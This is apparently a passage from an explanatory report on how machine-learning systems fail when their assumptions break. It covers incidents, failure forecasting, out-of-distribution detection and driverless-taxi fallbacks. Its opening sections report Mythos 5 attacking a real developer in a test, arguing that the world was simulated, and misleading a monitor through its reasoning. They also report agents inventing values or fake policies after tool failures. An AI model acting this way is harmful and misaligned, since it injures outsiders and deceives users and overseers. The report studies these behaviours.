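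Most of this evidence comes from the company whose models caused the incidents. The company has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR did not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is separate from this investigation and is based only on a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August.

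### The UK institute's experiments

The closest thing to an outside check concerns another incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity exercises. The exercise deliberately included internet access, so a hidden connection was not to blame. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

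Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the most serious of these runs in a simulation. They stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 acted against a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise. They then added up to 16 clarifications, to the effect that the developer was a real person or that the internet was real, to the summary from which the model would continue. They either let the model continue from each version for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation directly.

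After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs.

Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would cause real harm. How much their answers and actions differed depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, clear differences remained in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model's answer to a direct question is thus a poor guide to what it will do in the middle of a long task.

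The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models' rates are much lower than Anthropic's 31% and 33%, partly because Anthropic counted several kinds of severe harm and the institute counted only this one.

The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation that the models did not recognise as a test. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs.

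### The calendar as evidence

The institute also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model in the comparison. In 90% of its answers, for instance, it pointed out that the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. All 15 arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the task to continue, whereas ordinary mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion.

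One of the arguments, found in 12% of the answers, was that the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The same argument had appeared in Anthropic's incident, where Mythos 5 took the year as proof of staging, and the research model had considered whether it was in a "future-dated" copy of the world. In about 1% of answers to the UK institute, Mythos 5 cited the agreement between different websites about the date as a sign of a very good simulation. That agreement is evidence against a simulation, since a fake internet is more likely to contain inconsistencies than the real one.

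People use a model months or years after its training data end, so a correct date can look to the model like one in the future. Gemini 3 Pro drew a similar conclusion from real search results, but its final answers were nearly always reasonable. Mythos 5 made the same inference, which left it with one less reason to stop.

The model's reasoning can also mislead anyone who relies on it to supervise the model. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, a second model that reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the transcript included the chain of thought, and about 50% when it was given only the messages, tool calls and results.

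### Tools that return wrong answers

More ordinary agents assume that their tools work. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested what happens when tools fail by giving six language models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. In most trials, one tool call went wrong. The agent received an error message if the tool timed out, had disappeared or no longer accepted one of its inputs. In the fourth kind of fault, the call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong result, such as a number 20% to 60% too high or too low.

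A separate model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a silently wrong result. They also did so in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, partly because the settings produce genuine errors of their own. Silent faults raised the rate by 32 percentage points over that baseline, about half the increase from error messages.

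Three of the models were reasoning models, which deliberate before they act, and the other three were ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the others but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and they recovered no more often. Extra deliberation did not help them notice faults, much as 50,000 tokens of tests had not led the research model to the right conclusion.

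Recovery is difficult to measure because an agent that repeats a task without any fault ends in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool lowered that rate to 39.9%. No other fault, including wrong results, clearly lowered it. But this measure covers only the final state of the simulated systems, so an agent could pass a wrong figure on to its user and still count as having recovered.

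In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi (2026) tested what agents tell users when a tool returns something that cannot answer the question. An answer counted as dishonest if the model stated a value that the result did not support, or if it declined but invented a policy or limitation as the reason. Across 1,024 test items, models gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a missing, outdated or damaged value. A faulty tool can also make an agent less accurate than it would be without the tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) measures how often a corrupted result changes an answer that the agent gets right on its own.

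Small changes to the instructions had very different effects in the two experiments on faulty tools. Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check each result, but the agent did not notice more faults. Sethi required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The tasks differ in that many of Sethi's results were visibly unusable, such as empty or cut short, while Kraishan's wrong values looked normal. Requiring a statement can make a model act on a fault it can see, but it may not help when the fault is a wrong number that looks plausible.

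## Forecasting failure from test scores and from a model's internals

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by testing for a weakness they already suspected, or after the failures had caused harm. Developers would rather predict failures before release. The easiest forecast uses the model's accuracy on held-out data, which the developer already has. Models with equal scores can fail differently, but scores have been much more reliable for choosing between models whose scores differ widely.

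### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 image models on familiar test images and on shifted ones. The models ranged from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers and differed in settings, training time and amount of training data. For many shifts, accuracy on the familiar images predicted accuracy on the shifted ones almost perfectly.

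| Familiar images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | New photographs collected in nearly the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A repeat of the original collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
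| Wildlife photographs | Photographs from cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |

The wildlife figure is for models pre-trained on ImageNet. For models trained only on the wildlife photographs, R² was 0.536.

These lines appear after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On the new scale, going from 98% to 99% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. The line is

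Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b

For the new CIFAR-10 photographs, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a = 0.842 and b = −0.216. A model with 80% accuracy on the old photographs should therefore get about 69% on the new ones, one with 90% should get about 81%, and one with 95% should get about 88%. Every model does worse by a predictable amount, and the ranking stays the same.

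Miller and colleagues explain such lines with a simplified case. Inputs from two classes are scattered around the points μ and −μ, with spread σ in each of d dimensions. A linear classifier whose weights θ have length 1 then has Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ·μ/σ. Suppose a shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in some direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. The formula becomes

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

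Only the last term can move a classifier off the line. If Δ is a random direction, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, which is tiny in thousands of dimensions. With α = γ = 1, β = 3σ and d = 10,000, a random direction typically changes the accuracy of a 97.7% accurate classifier by about 0.2 percentage points, but the worst direction lowers it to 16%. The line therefore depends on the shift being unrelated to the classifier's particular weaknesses. KataGo's adversary was trained to find those weaknesses, so there was no reason to expect KataGo's good average record to protect it.

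### Agreement in place of labels

To draw the line, a developer needs labels for the shifted data, which can be expensive. Baek and colleagues estimated the line without labels by measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer. Whenever accuracy before and after a shift lay on a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

A developer can therefore measure how often each pair of models agrees on familiar and on unfamiliar inputs, fit a line to the results on the probit scale, and use it to predict each model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs from its known accuracy on familiar ones. For the new CIFAR-10 photographs, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It predicts 88.6% accuracy on the new photographs for a model with 95% accuracy on the old ones, while the line fitted to the models' true accuracies predicts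 87.9%.

A refined version of the method was off by an average of 1.1 percentage points for these photographs and 1.3 for the satellite images. The error rose to 5.5 points for tissue samples from a new hospital and 5.0 for the wildlife cameras, where accuracy did not lie on a tight line. Agreement did not lie on a tight line either, so a developer could have seen without any labels that the estimates might be unreliable. The method needs at least three models, but copies saved at different stages of one training run can be enough.

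This is harder when the models are lightly retrained copies of one large pre-trained model, as is now common, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. They then agree too often on unfamiliar inputs, which makes the forecast too optimistic. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tried three ways to make the copies differ. Only starting the last layer from different random weights worked reliably. With that change, forecasts on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy, compared with 37% when the copies differed only in the order of their training data. For language tasks, the forecasting method also worked on a mixture of models that different organisations had pre-trained on different text.

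### Where the line breaks

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study is tumour detection in tissue samples. Models were tested on slides from a hospital that was not in their training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

A higher test score can even predict a worse result on new data. In an invented example, classifying animals by shape is right 90% of the time in both familiar and new photographs, while classifying them by background is right 95% of the time in familiar photographs and 5% of the time in new ones. A model that uses the background for a share q of its decisions then scores 90 + 5q on familiar photographs and 90 − 85q on new ones. For each point it gains on familiar photographs, it loses 17 points on new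 ones.

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports such trade-offs in the tissue data and in four of five other data sets. In the tissue experiment, the researchers retrained the last layer of ten pre-trained networks, using different random seeds and one to ten passes over the data. For almost every network, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. The versions differed only slightly in accuracy on the familiar hospitals, and the pattern became obvious only when the researchers added models trained to rely on different features.

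The researchers think earlier studies missed the inverse trend because their models were too similar. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trend disappeared. A developer who always keeps the version with the best ordinary score will miss the versions that would have done better after the shift.

An average can also hide a trade-off. Suppose 10% of the new photographs have misleading backgrounds. Model A gets 90% of the ordinary photographs right and 60% of the misleading ones, while model B gets 95% and 40%. B scores higher overall, 89.5% to 87%, so accuracy appears to be on the line even though B is much worse on the misleading photographs.

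In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard shifted data sets for groups of examples like these. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and on unfamiliar data was 0.86. Within a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60. For instance, models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining.

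A search for a negative correlation is likely to find one somewhere, so the researchers checked the subsets on models not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and in a collection of sketches the search found only a small subset with a negative one. The search needs labels for the new data, so it can reveal a hidden weakness in a benchmark, but a hospital with only unlabelled scans can't use it to predict failure.

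*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares many methods that forecast without labels and finds that they fail on the same kind of shift, where a shortcut is strongly tied to the right answer in some groups of examples but not in others. The methods ranked models fairly well when the groups differed only in the type of object shown. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the line is an artefact of benchmarks whose shifts do not make shortcuts harmful.

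It is hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a large language model, because pre-training covers so much text. Even small changes to a question can cause errors. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) varied simple problems without changing their structure or difficulty, and the models' success rates still fluctuated strongly. Reasoning models did clearly better but also fluctuated. Standard benchmarks with harder problems had not revealed this weakness. The paper came out in January 2026, so the newest models may fluctuate less.

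Assuming that a language model's result on one unfamiliar data set applies to others is also risky. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so scores on any two test sets will seem related. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore uses partial correlations, which remove the part of each score explained by in-distribution performance and measure whether the remaining parts are still correlated.

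### How many errors, and which ones

Even a perfect forecast of accuracy would leave out much of what a user needs to know. If two models each get 80% of 1,000 new X-rays right, each makes 200 errors, but they may be wrong on all the same X-rays or on none of the same ones. For example, one model may raise 200 false alarms while the other misses 200 tumours.

Equal averages hid differences of this kind in the seed experiments and in CoinRun. Predicting which errors a model will make requires knowing something about how it produces its answers. For example, the attention patterns of the bracket networks helped predict which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings.

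### Checking whether a mechanism still works

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether each of a language model's answers would be right. They found the internal steps the model uses to answer familiar questions correctly, then checked whether it still used those steps on unfamiliar ones. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights.

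One task asks whether an item's price falls within a range, for example "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." Earlier research proposed that language models do this with a simple procedure that compares the price with the lower limit and the upper limit, and answers yes if it passes both tests.

To find where the model stores the result of the upper test, the researchers swap activations between prompts. A $12 item passes only the lower test, so the model answers no, while a $7 item passes both. If a set of directions in the activations holds the result of the upper test, copying their values from the $7 run into the $12 run should change the answer to yes. Distributed Alignment Search adjusts the directions until such swaps give the expected answer as often as possible. The researchers trained it on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. The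 swaps worked best on the activations at the item's price, around layers 8 to 10 for the lower test and 11 to 12 for the upper one.

The researchers then give the model an unfamiliar prompt, such as one that uses £ instead of $. Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether an item at £7 falls within a range of £5 to £10. If it used its normal procedure, it should have stored "true" for both tests. In counterfactual simulation, the researchers insert the stored value into familiar prompts and check whether it has the expected effect. The table shows this for the upper test.

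| Familiar prompt | Lower test | Upper test | Normal answer | Expected answer after inserting "true" for the upper test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 to $10, item $12 | true | false | no | yes |
| $8 to $15, item $18 | true | false | no | yes |
| $5 to $10, item $3 | false | true | no | no |

The score is the share of insertions that give the expected answer. If 19 out of 20 do, the model probably computed the test normally and its answer is probably right. If only 11 do, the model reached its answer some other way, and the answer is less trustworthy. However, it seems that a wrong answer can also score high. If the model misread £7 as £70, for example, it could store a clear "false" for the upper test and answer no.

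Value probing is an alternative that takes fewer resources. The researchers train a probe to read the stored value, here "true" or "false", and use the probe's confidence as the score. An activation halfway between the two values suggests that the model did not carry out the step properly. A linear probe becomes more confident further from its boundary, as did the classifiers Hein and colleagues studied. A very unusual activation may therefore get a high score, although the researchers expected low confidence for activations unlike any in training.

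### Results on five tasks

The researchers compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its own answer. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROC scores for one unfamiliar version of each task. For confidence, it shows the best of several measures.

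| Task | Change | Confidence | Right-or-wrong probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a price is in a range | Different currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Pick the name that is not repeated | Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Name a city's country | Examples all from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | An extra, misleading option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
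| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings tested and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. One exception was a version of the Harry Potter task with longer passages, where confidence scored 0.93 and counterfactual simulation 0.86.

The price task shows why a method's test score can be misleading. On familiar prompts, the right-or-wrong probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91, so a developer would have chosen the probe. When the currency changed, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation to 0.86. The probe had probably learned a shortcut that worked for dollar prompts.

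The city task included shifts of different sizes, and confidence predicted the model's errors less well when there were more of them. When all the examples in the prompt came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.93. When the examples came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of the best confidence measure fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

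### Using a mechanism to design a failure

Knowing how a mechanism works can also suggest an input that will break it. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and compares it with the length of earlier lines. To do so, some of its attention heads attend to the previous line break.

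The researchers noticed that in some texts these heads also attended to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of changes to computer code. When they inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, the heads attended less to the line break, and the model became less likely to start a new line where one was due. A tester without this knowledge would have had little reason to try "@@" in prose. But the prediction required a detailed study of one narrow skill, and the error was harmless.

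### Why internal forecasts are not yet routine

Counterfactual simulation requires a lot of computation, which is one obstacle to using it. If an answer takes N steps to generate and the check uses K familiar prompts, the method takes about N × K steps, while reading the model's confidence takes N. Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-weight model because they lacked the computing power. In a 13-billion-weight model, it still predicted errors on familiar versions of the city task well, with an AUROC of 0.88. Value probing takes less computation than generating the answer, but it was also much less reliable.

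Researchers also need to know what procedure to look for. They could write down the whole procedure for the price task, but exam questions on law and algebra have little in common except their multiple-choice format. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79, slightly below confidence at 0.81. The shifts in these experiments left the task unchanged. It is much less clear which internal steps to check when an agent spends hours breaking into a simulated network.

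The explanation may itself depend on an assumption that fails. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that researchers should use explanations to evaluate models, but warn that current ones often break down under distribution shift. They imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A unit that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender, and researchers could not tell which from that data. They also cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat conversations, but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. The bracket networks are another reason for caution, because some of the attention heads that predicted the nesting rule were working against it.

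Developers can avoid some of these problems by building the structure in from the start. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) examines a classifier made of small modules, each of which looks up its output in a table. A module with three yes-or-no inputs has eight rows in its table. If training covered only six of them, the developer knows before deployment that the data did not determine the other two, whereas an ordinary neural network provides no such list of gaps.

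### What each method can forecast today

| Question | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which model will probably do best after a mild shift? | In-distribution accuracy | Evidence that the line holds for shifts of this kind |
| Roughly how many errors will a model make on these inputs? | Agreement between models | Unlabelled examples and at least three sufficiently different models |
| Is this particular answer likely to be right? | Counterfactual simulation | Access to the activations and a known procedure for the task |
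| What input would break this skill? | Detailed study of the mechanism | A tested explanation of that skill |

For the second question, labelling a small sample is often better than any forecast. By labelling 400 randomly chosen examples from the new setting, a developer can measure an accuracy of around 80% to within about 4 percentage points. This works even when a shortcut has stopped predicting the right answer, but only if the new setting already exists and someone can collect examples from it.

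It is harder to forecast what mistake a model will make. Counterfactual simulation can flag an answer as doubtful without indicating the kind of mistake. Researchers studying the bracket networks came closer to predicting the mistake because they knew the candidate rules in advance, whereas Beckmann and colleagues could explain the taxi network's illegal turns only after seeing many of them.

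## Detecting a broken assumption and falling back safely

Varied training, such as the CoinRun levels where the coin was moved, removes some bad assumptions in advance. But developers can rarely predict exactly which mistake a model will make, so they also try to limit the harm when an assumption fails during use. To do this, the system needs a way to detect the failure and a safer action to fall back on.

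### Writing the assumption down

Engineers can state what a component relies on in a contract, which guarantees a certain output if certain conditions hold. For example, a thermometer might be guaranteed to read within half a degree of the true temperature as long as the air is between −20 and 50 degrees. When components work together, one component's guarantee is often another's assumption. In a driverless car, a tracker might guarantee accurate positions for nearby objects in dry weather, and the collision software's guarantee might depend on those positions being right. In heavy rain, the tracker's guarantee no longer holds, so neither does the collision software's, even though that software hasn't changed.

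For driverless cars, the written conditions are called the operational design domain and cover things such as location, time of day, weather and type of road. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this approach suits physical parts, because a simple sensor can detect when the temperature has left the permitted range, but suits neural networks less well. People describe the domain in human terms, but a network receives arrays of numbers and may have difficulty in different conditions than people do. Fog may cause a network no trouble, but it may classify street art on a building as a bus, as the image-recognition program YOLO v5 did.

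Ryan and McDermid therefore propose examining the trained model to find out where it actually works, and planning the safety measures around that. They are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the model's internal features into terms that a safety engineer can use, and repeat the work whenever retraining changes them. A strict contract also reduces service, since a taxi that may drive only in dry weather can't carry passengers or earn money when it rains.

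### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

"The input resembles the training data" is a harder condition to check than a temperature. Out-of-distribution detectors give each input a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The model's own confidence is a poor score, partly because it can approach 100% far from the training data. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposes a widely used alternative. If a classifier computes the scores s₁, s₂, … for its classes, the energy of an input is

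E(x) = −log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. Unlike softmax probabilities, energy depends on how large the scores are overall, as this invented example shows.

| Input | Class scores | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (10, 2, 1) | 99.95% | −10.0 |
| Unfamiliar | (5, −3, −4) | 99.95% | −5.0 |

In a pair of real images from the 2020 paper, the classifier's confidence was 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the unfamiliar one. Their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so a threshold between those two values separates the images even though the confidences are nearly equal.

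The calculation takes almost no extra computing, but it can fail in several ways. *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get higher scores than others even when the evidence is no stronger, so the energy partly depends on the predicted class. It corrects for this by subtracting each class's average score first. *CORE* (2026) describes the more basic problem that these detectors miss any unfamiliar input that produces confident scores. The enlarged input in the earlier cat-and-dog example is an extreme case. At α = 100 its scores were 12 and 20, so its energy is about −20, and the detector would accept it as more familiar than the familiar input in the table.

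Other detectors measure how far an input's activations lie from those of the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that neither unusual activations nor an unsure prediction shows whether an input came from outside the training distribution. If a network that sorts cats from dogs has learned no feature that separates dogs from wolves, a wolf produces activations typical of a dog, so no threshold will detect it.

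Developers can train a detector on examples of unfamiliar data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that when the energy method is trained this way, the ideal result is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar data from those particular examples. Relying on such a detector means assuming that future unfamiliar data will resemble the examples its developers collected.

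### How well detectors work

Researchers usually test a detector by treating one data set as familiar and another as unfamiliar. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "near" unfamiliar data, which resemble the familiar data, from "far" data, which are easier to detect. The table gives results from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), whose detector uses a model trained on images and text. The last column shows the detector's error rate on one group, familiar or unfamiliar, when its threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly.

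| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 0.84 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.97 | 18% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.84 | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | over 0.99 | 0.01% |

Some near data are even harder to detect. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.73 for one ImageNet network on SSB-hard, a near data set.

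Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and that one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995. If a person spends a minute on each alarm, reviewing them all to find those 95 takes about 85 hours. Raising the threshold for an alarm saves time, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

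### When the input looks the same

A detector that examines only inputs cannot detect a change in P(y|x), the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, if P(x), the distribution of inputs, stays the same. The traffic-light controller from the first section had this problem when traffic patterns changed. Such a detector receives the same mix of inputs before and after the change, so it produces the same mix of scores and raises alarms just as often. Its AUROC for telling the new situation from the old one is 0.5, even if it is very good at detecting unusual images. Checks on a model's internal steps have the same limit, because the model may carry out its usual procedure perfectly after that procedure has stopped giving correct outputs.

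The system then needs other evidence, such as whether its predictions come true. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of cases wrong, and a change in the world raises this to 20%. If its operators check batches of 50 cases and raise an alarm at seven or more errors, about 1% of batches before the change will set off a false alarm, and about 90% of batches after the change will set off a correct one. But the operators need the right answers for all 50 cases. A traffic controller can get them by counting the cars a few minutes later, whereas a lender may wait years to find out who repays.

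### Disagreement between models

Comparing models that fit the training data equally well but in different ways can also help detect a broken assumption. When the second thermometer failed in the earlier example, a model that used only the first reading returned 10 and one that used only the second returned 0. The gap shows that one of the thermometers is faulty, but not which one.

Ordinary training may never produce such a pair, because every run tends to favour the same easy cue. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, force the models apart. For each model they compute the input gradient g, a list of how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. They then train the models together, adding a penalty for each pair:

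penalty = cos²(g₁, g₂)

For linear models, the gradient is the list of weights. Two thermometer models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a penalty of 0, two with weights (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) have a penalty of 0.5, and two identical models have a penalty of 1.

In images, models can satisfy this penalty by each relying on a different small set of pixels, which is useless. A second penalty therefore discourages sensitivity to changes that don't occur in natural images. The method learns what those natural changes look like from unlabelled images, ideally including the kinds of images the models will meet in use.

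They tested the method on collages of four small pictures. In training, all four pictures indicated the right label. In each test, only one did, and the other three were random.

| Informative picture | Ordinary training | Best of eight varied models | Trained on that test's kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Item of clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
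| Car or truck | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

The ordinary network used only the digit and was guessing in the other three tests. After further training on the parts of the image each relied on, the varied models had found all four cues. The figures are for the best model on each test, and picking that model requires labelled examples. Teney and colleagues used the models to find overlooked cues, so the experiment does not measure how well disagreement between models would detect a broken assumption.

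They also applied the method to the tissue slides from a new hospital described in the previous section, keeping a pre-trained network fixed and retraining only its last step. With ordinary training, models trained from different random seeds all reached about 68% accuracy on the new hospital's slides. Of 12 models trained with the penalties, the best reached 82%. The ordinary models would probably have disagreed very little with each other, even though much higher accuracy was possible from the same features.

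Two methods from the same period directly train a pair of models to disagree as much as possible on unfamiliar data. Teney and colleagues note that a pair cannot cover all four separate cues in a task like the collages.

### Agreeing and being wrong

Checking whether the models disagree does not detect a failed assumption that they share. For example, if both thermometers drift by the same amount, the two models still agree, but both are wrong.

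Agreement among models is much less reassuring when they share even some of their assumptions. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together on 0.1% of questions. If half of each model's errors instead come from a shortcut that all three use, they are all wrong together on about 5% of questions, fifty times as many, and each time the user sees a unanimous answer. Lightly retrained copies of one large pre-trained model are likely to have this problem, since Saxena and colleagues found that such copies agree too often on unfamiliar inputs.

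Disagreement also causes false alarms. If a system raised an alarm whenever the two ResNet-50 copies in the study by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed, it would do so for about one ordinary photograph in six. Running several models takes more memory and computation than running one.

### Waymo and the dark traffic lights

Once an alarm goes off, the system needs to fall back on simpler or safer behaviour that does not depend on the broken assumption. Driverless taxis have well-documented fallbacks, partly because regulators ask what went wrong.

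On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis there, told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request to a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

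The cars had usually recognised the dark traffic lights correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, answers came late, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It had introduced the requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and was still adapting them to a much larger fleet.

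Asking a remote operator for help at a dark traffic light is a sensible precaution for one car, but a rough calculation shows how it can fail for a fleet. Waymo said at a hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The other figures here are invented. Suppose each operator can answer one request a minute, or 70 a minute in total. If each car sends one request an hour, the operators receive 50 a minute and can keep up. Now suppose that 800 cars in a blackout each reach a dark light after every 4 minutes of driving and always send a request. Even if the operators ignored every other city, they would need more than 11 minutes to answer 800 requests. Each car would spend 4 of those minutes driving and about 7 waiting at a light. If the cars sent a request at only one dark light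 in ten, the operators could handle the blackout and the other cities together.

The design relied on cars needing help at different times. A blackout breaks that assumption because it affects hundreds of cars at once, much as a shared shortcut makes several models fail on the same question. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the episode as a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

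Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., using the regulator's category for stops that require outside help. Some were not at dark traffic lights, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED and the county transport authority, SFCTA, describe more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 Waymo cars were in the area.

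Much of the burden fell on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The hotline was a fallback for problems that a car and its remote assistant could not solve, and the same blackout overloaded it.

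Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These changes deal with power cuts. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and that the company again paused its San Francisco service.

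### Cruise and the manoeuvre that was meant to be safe

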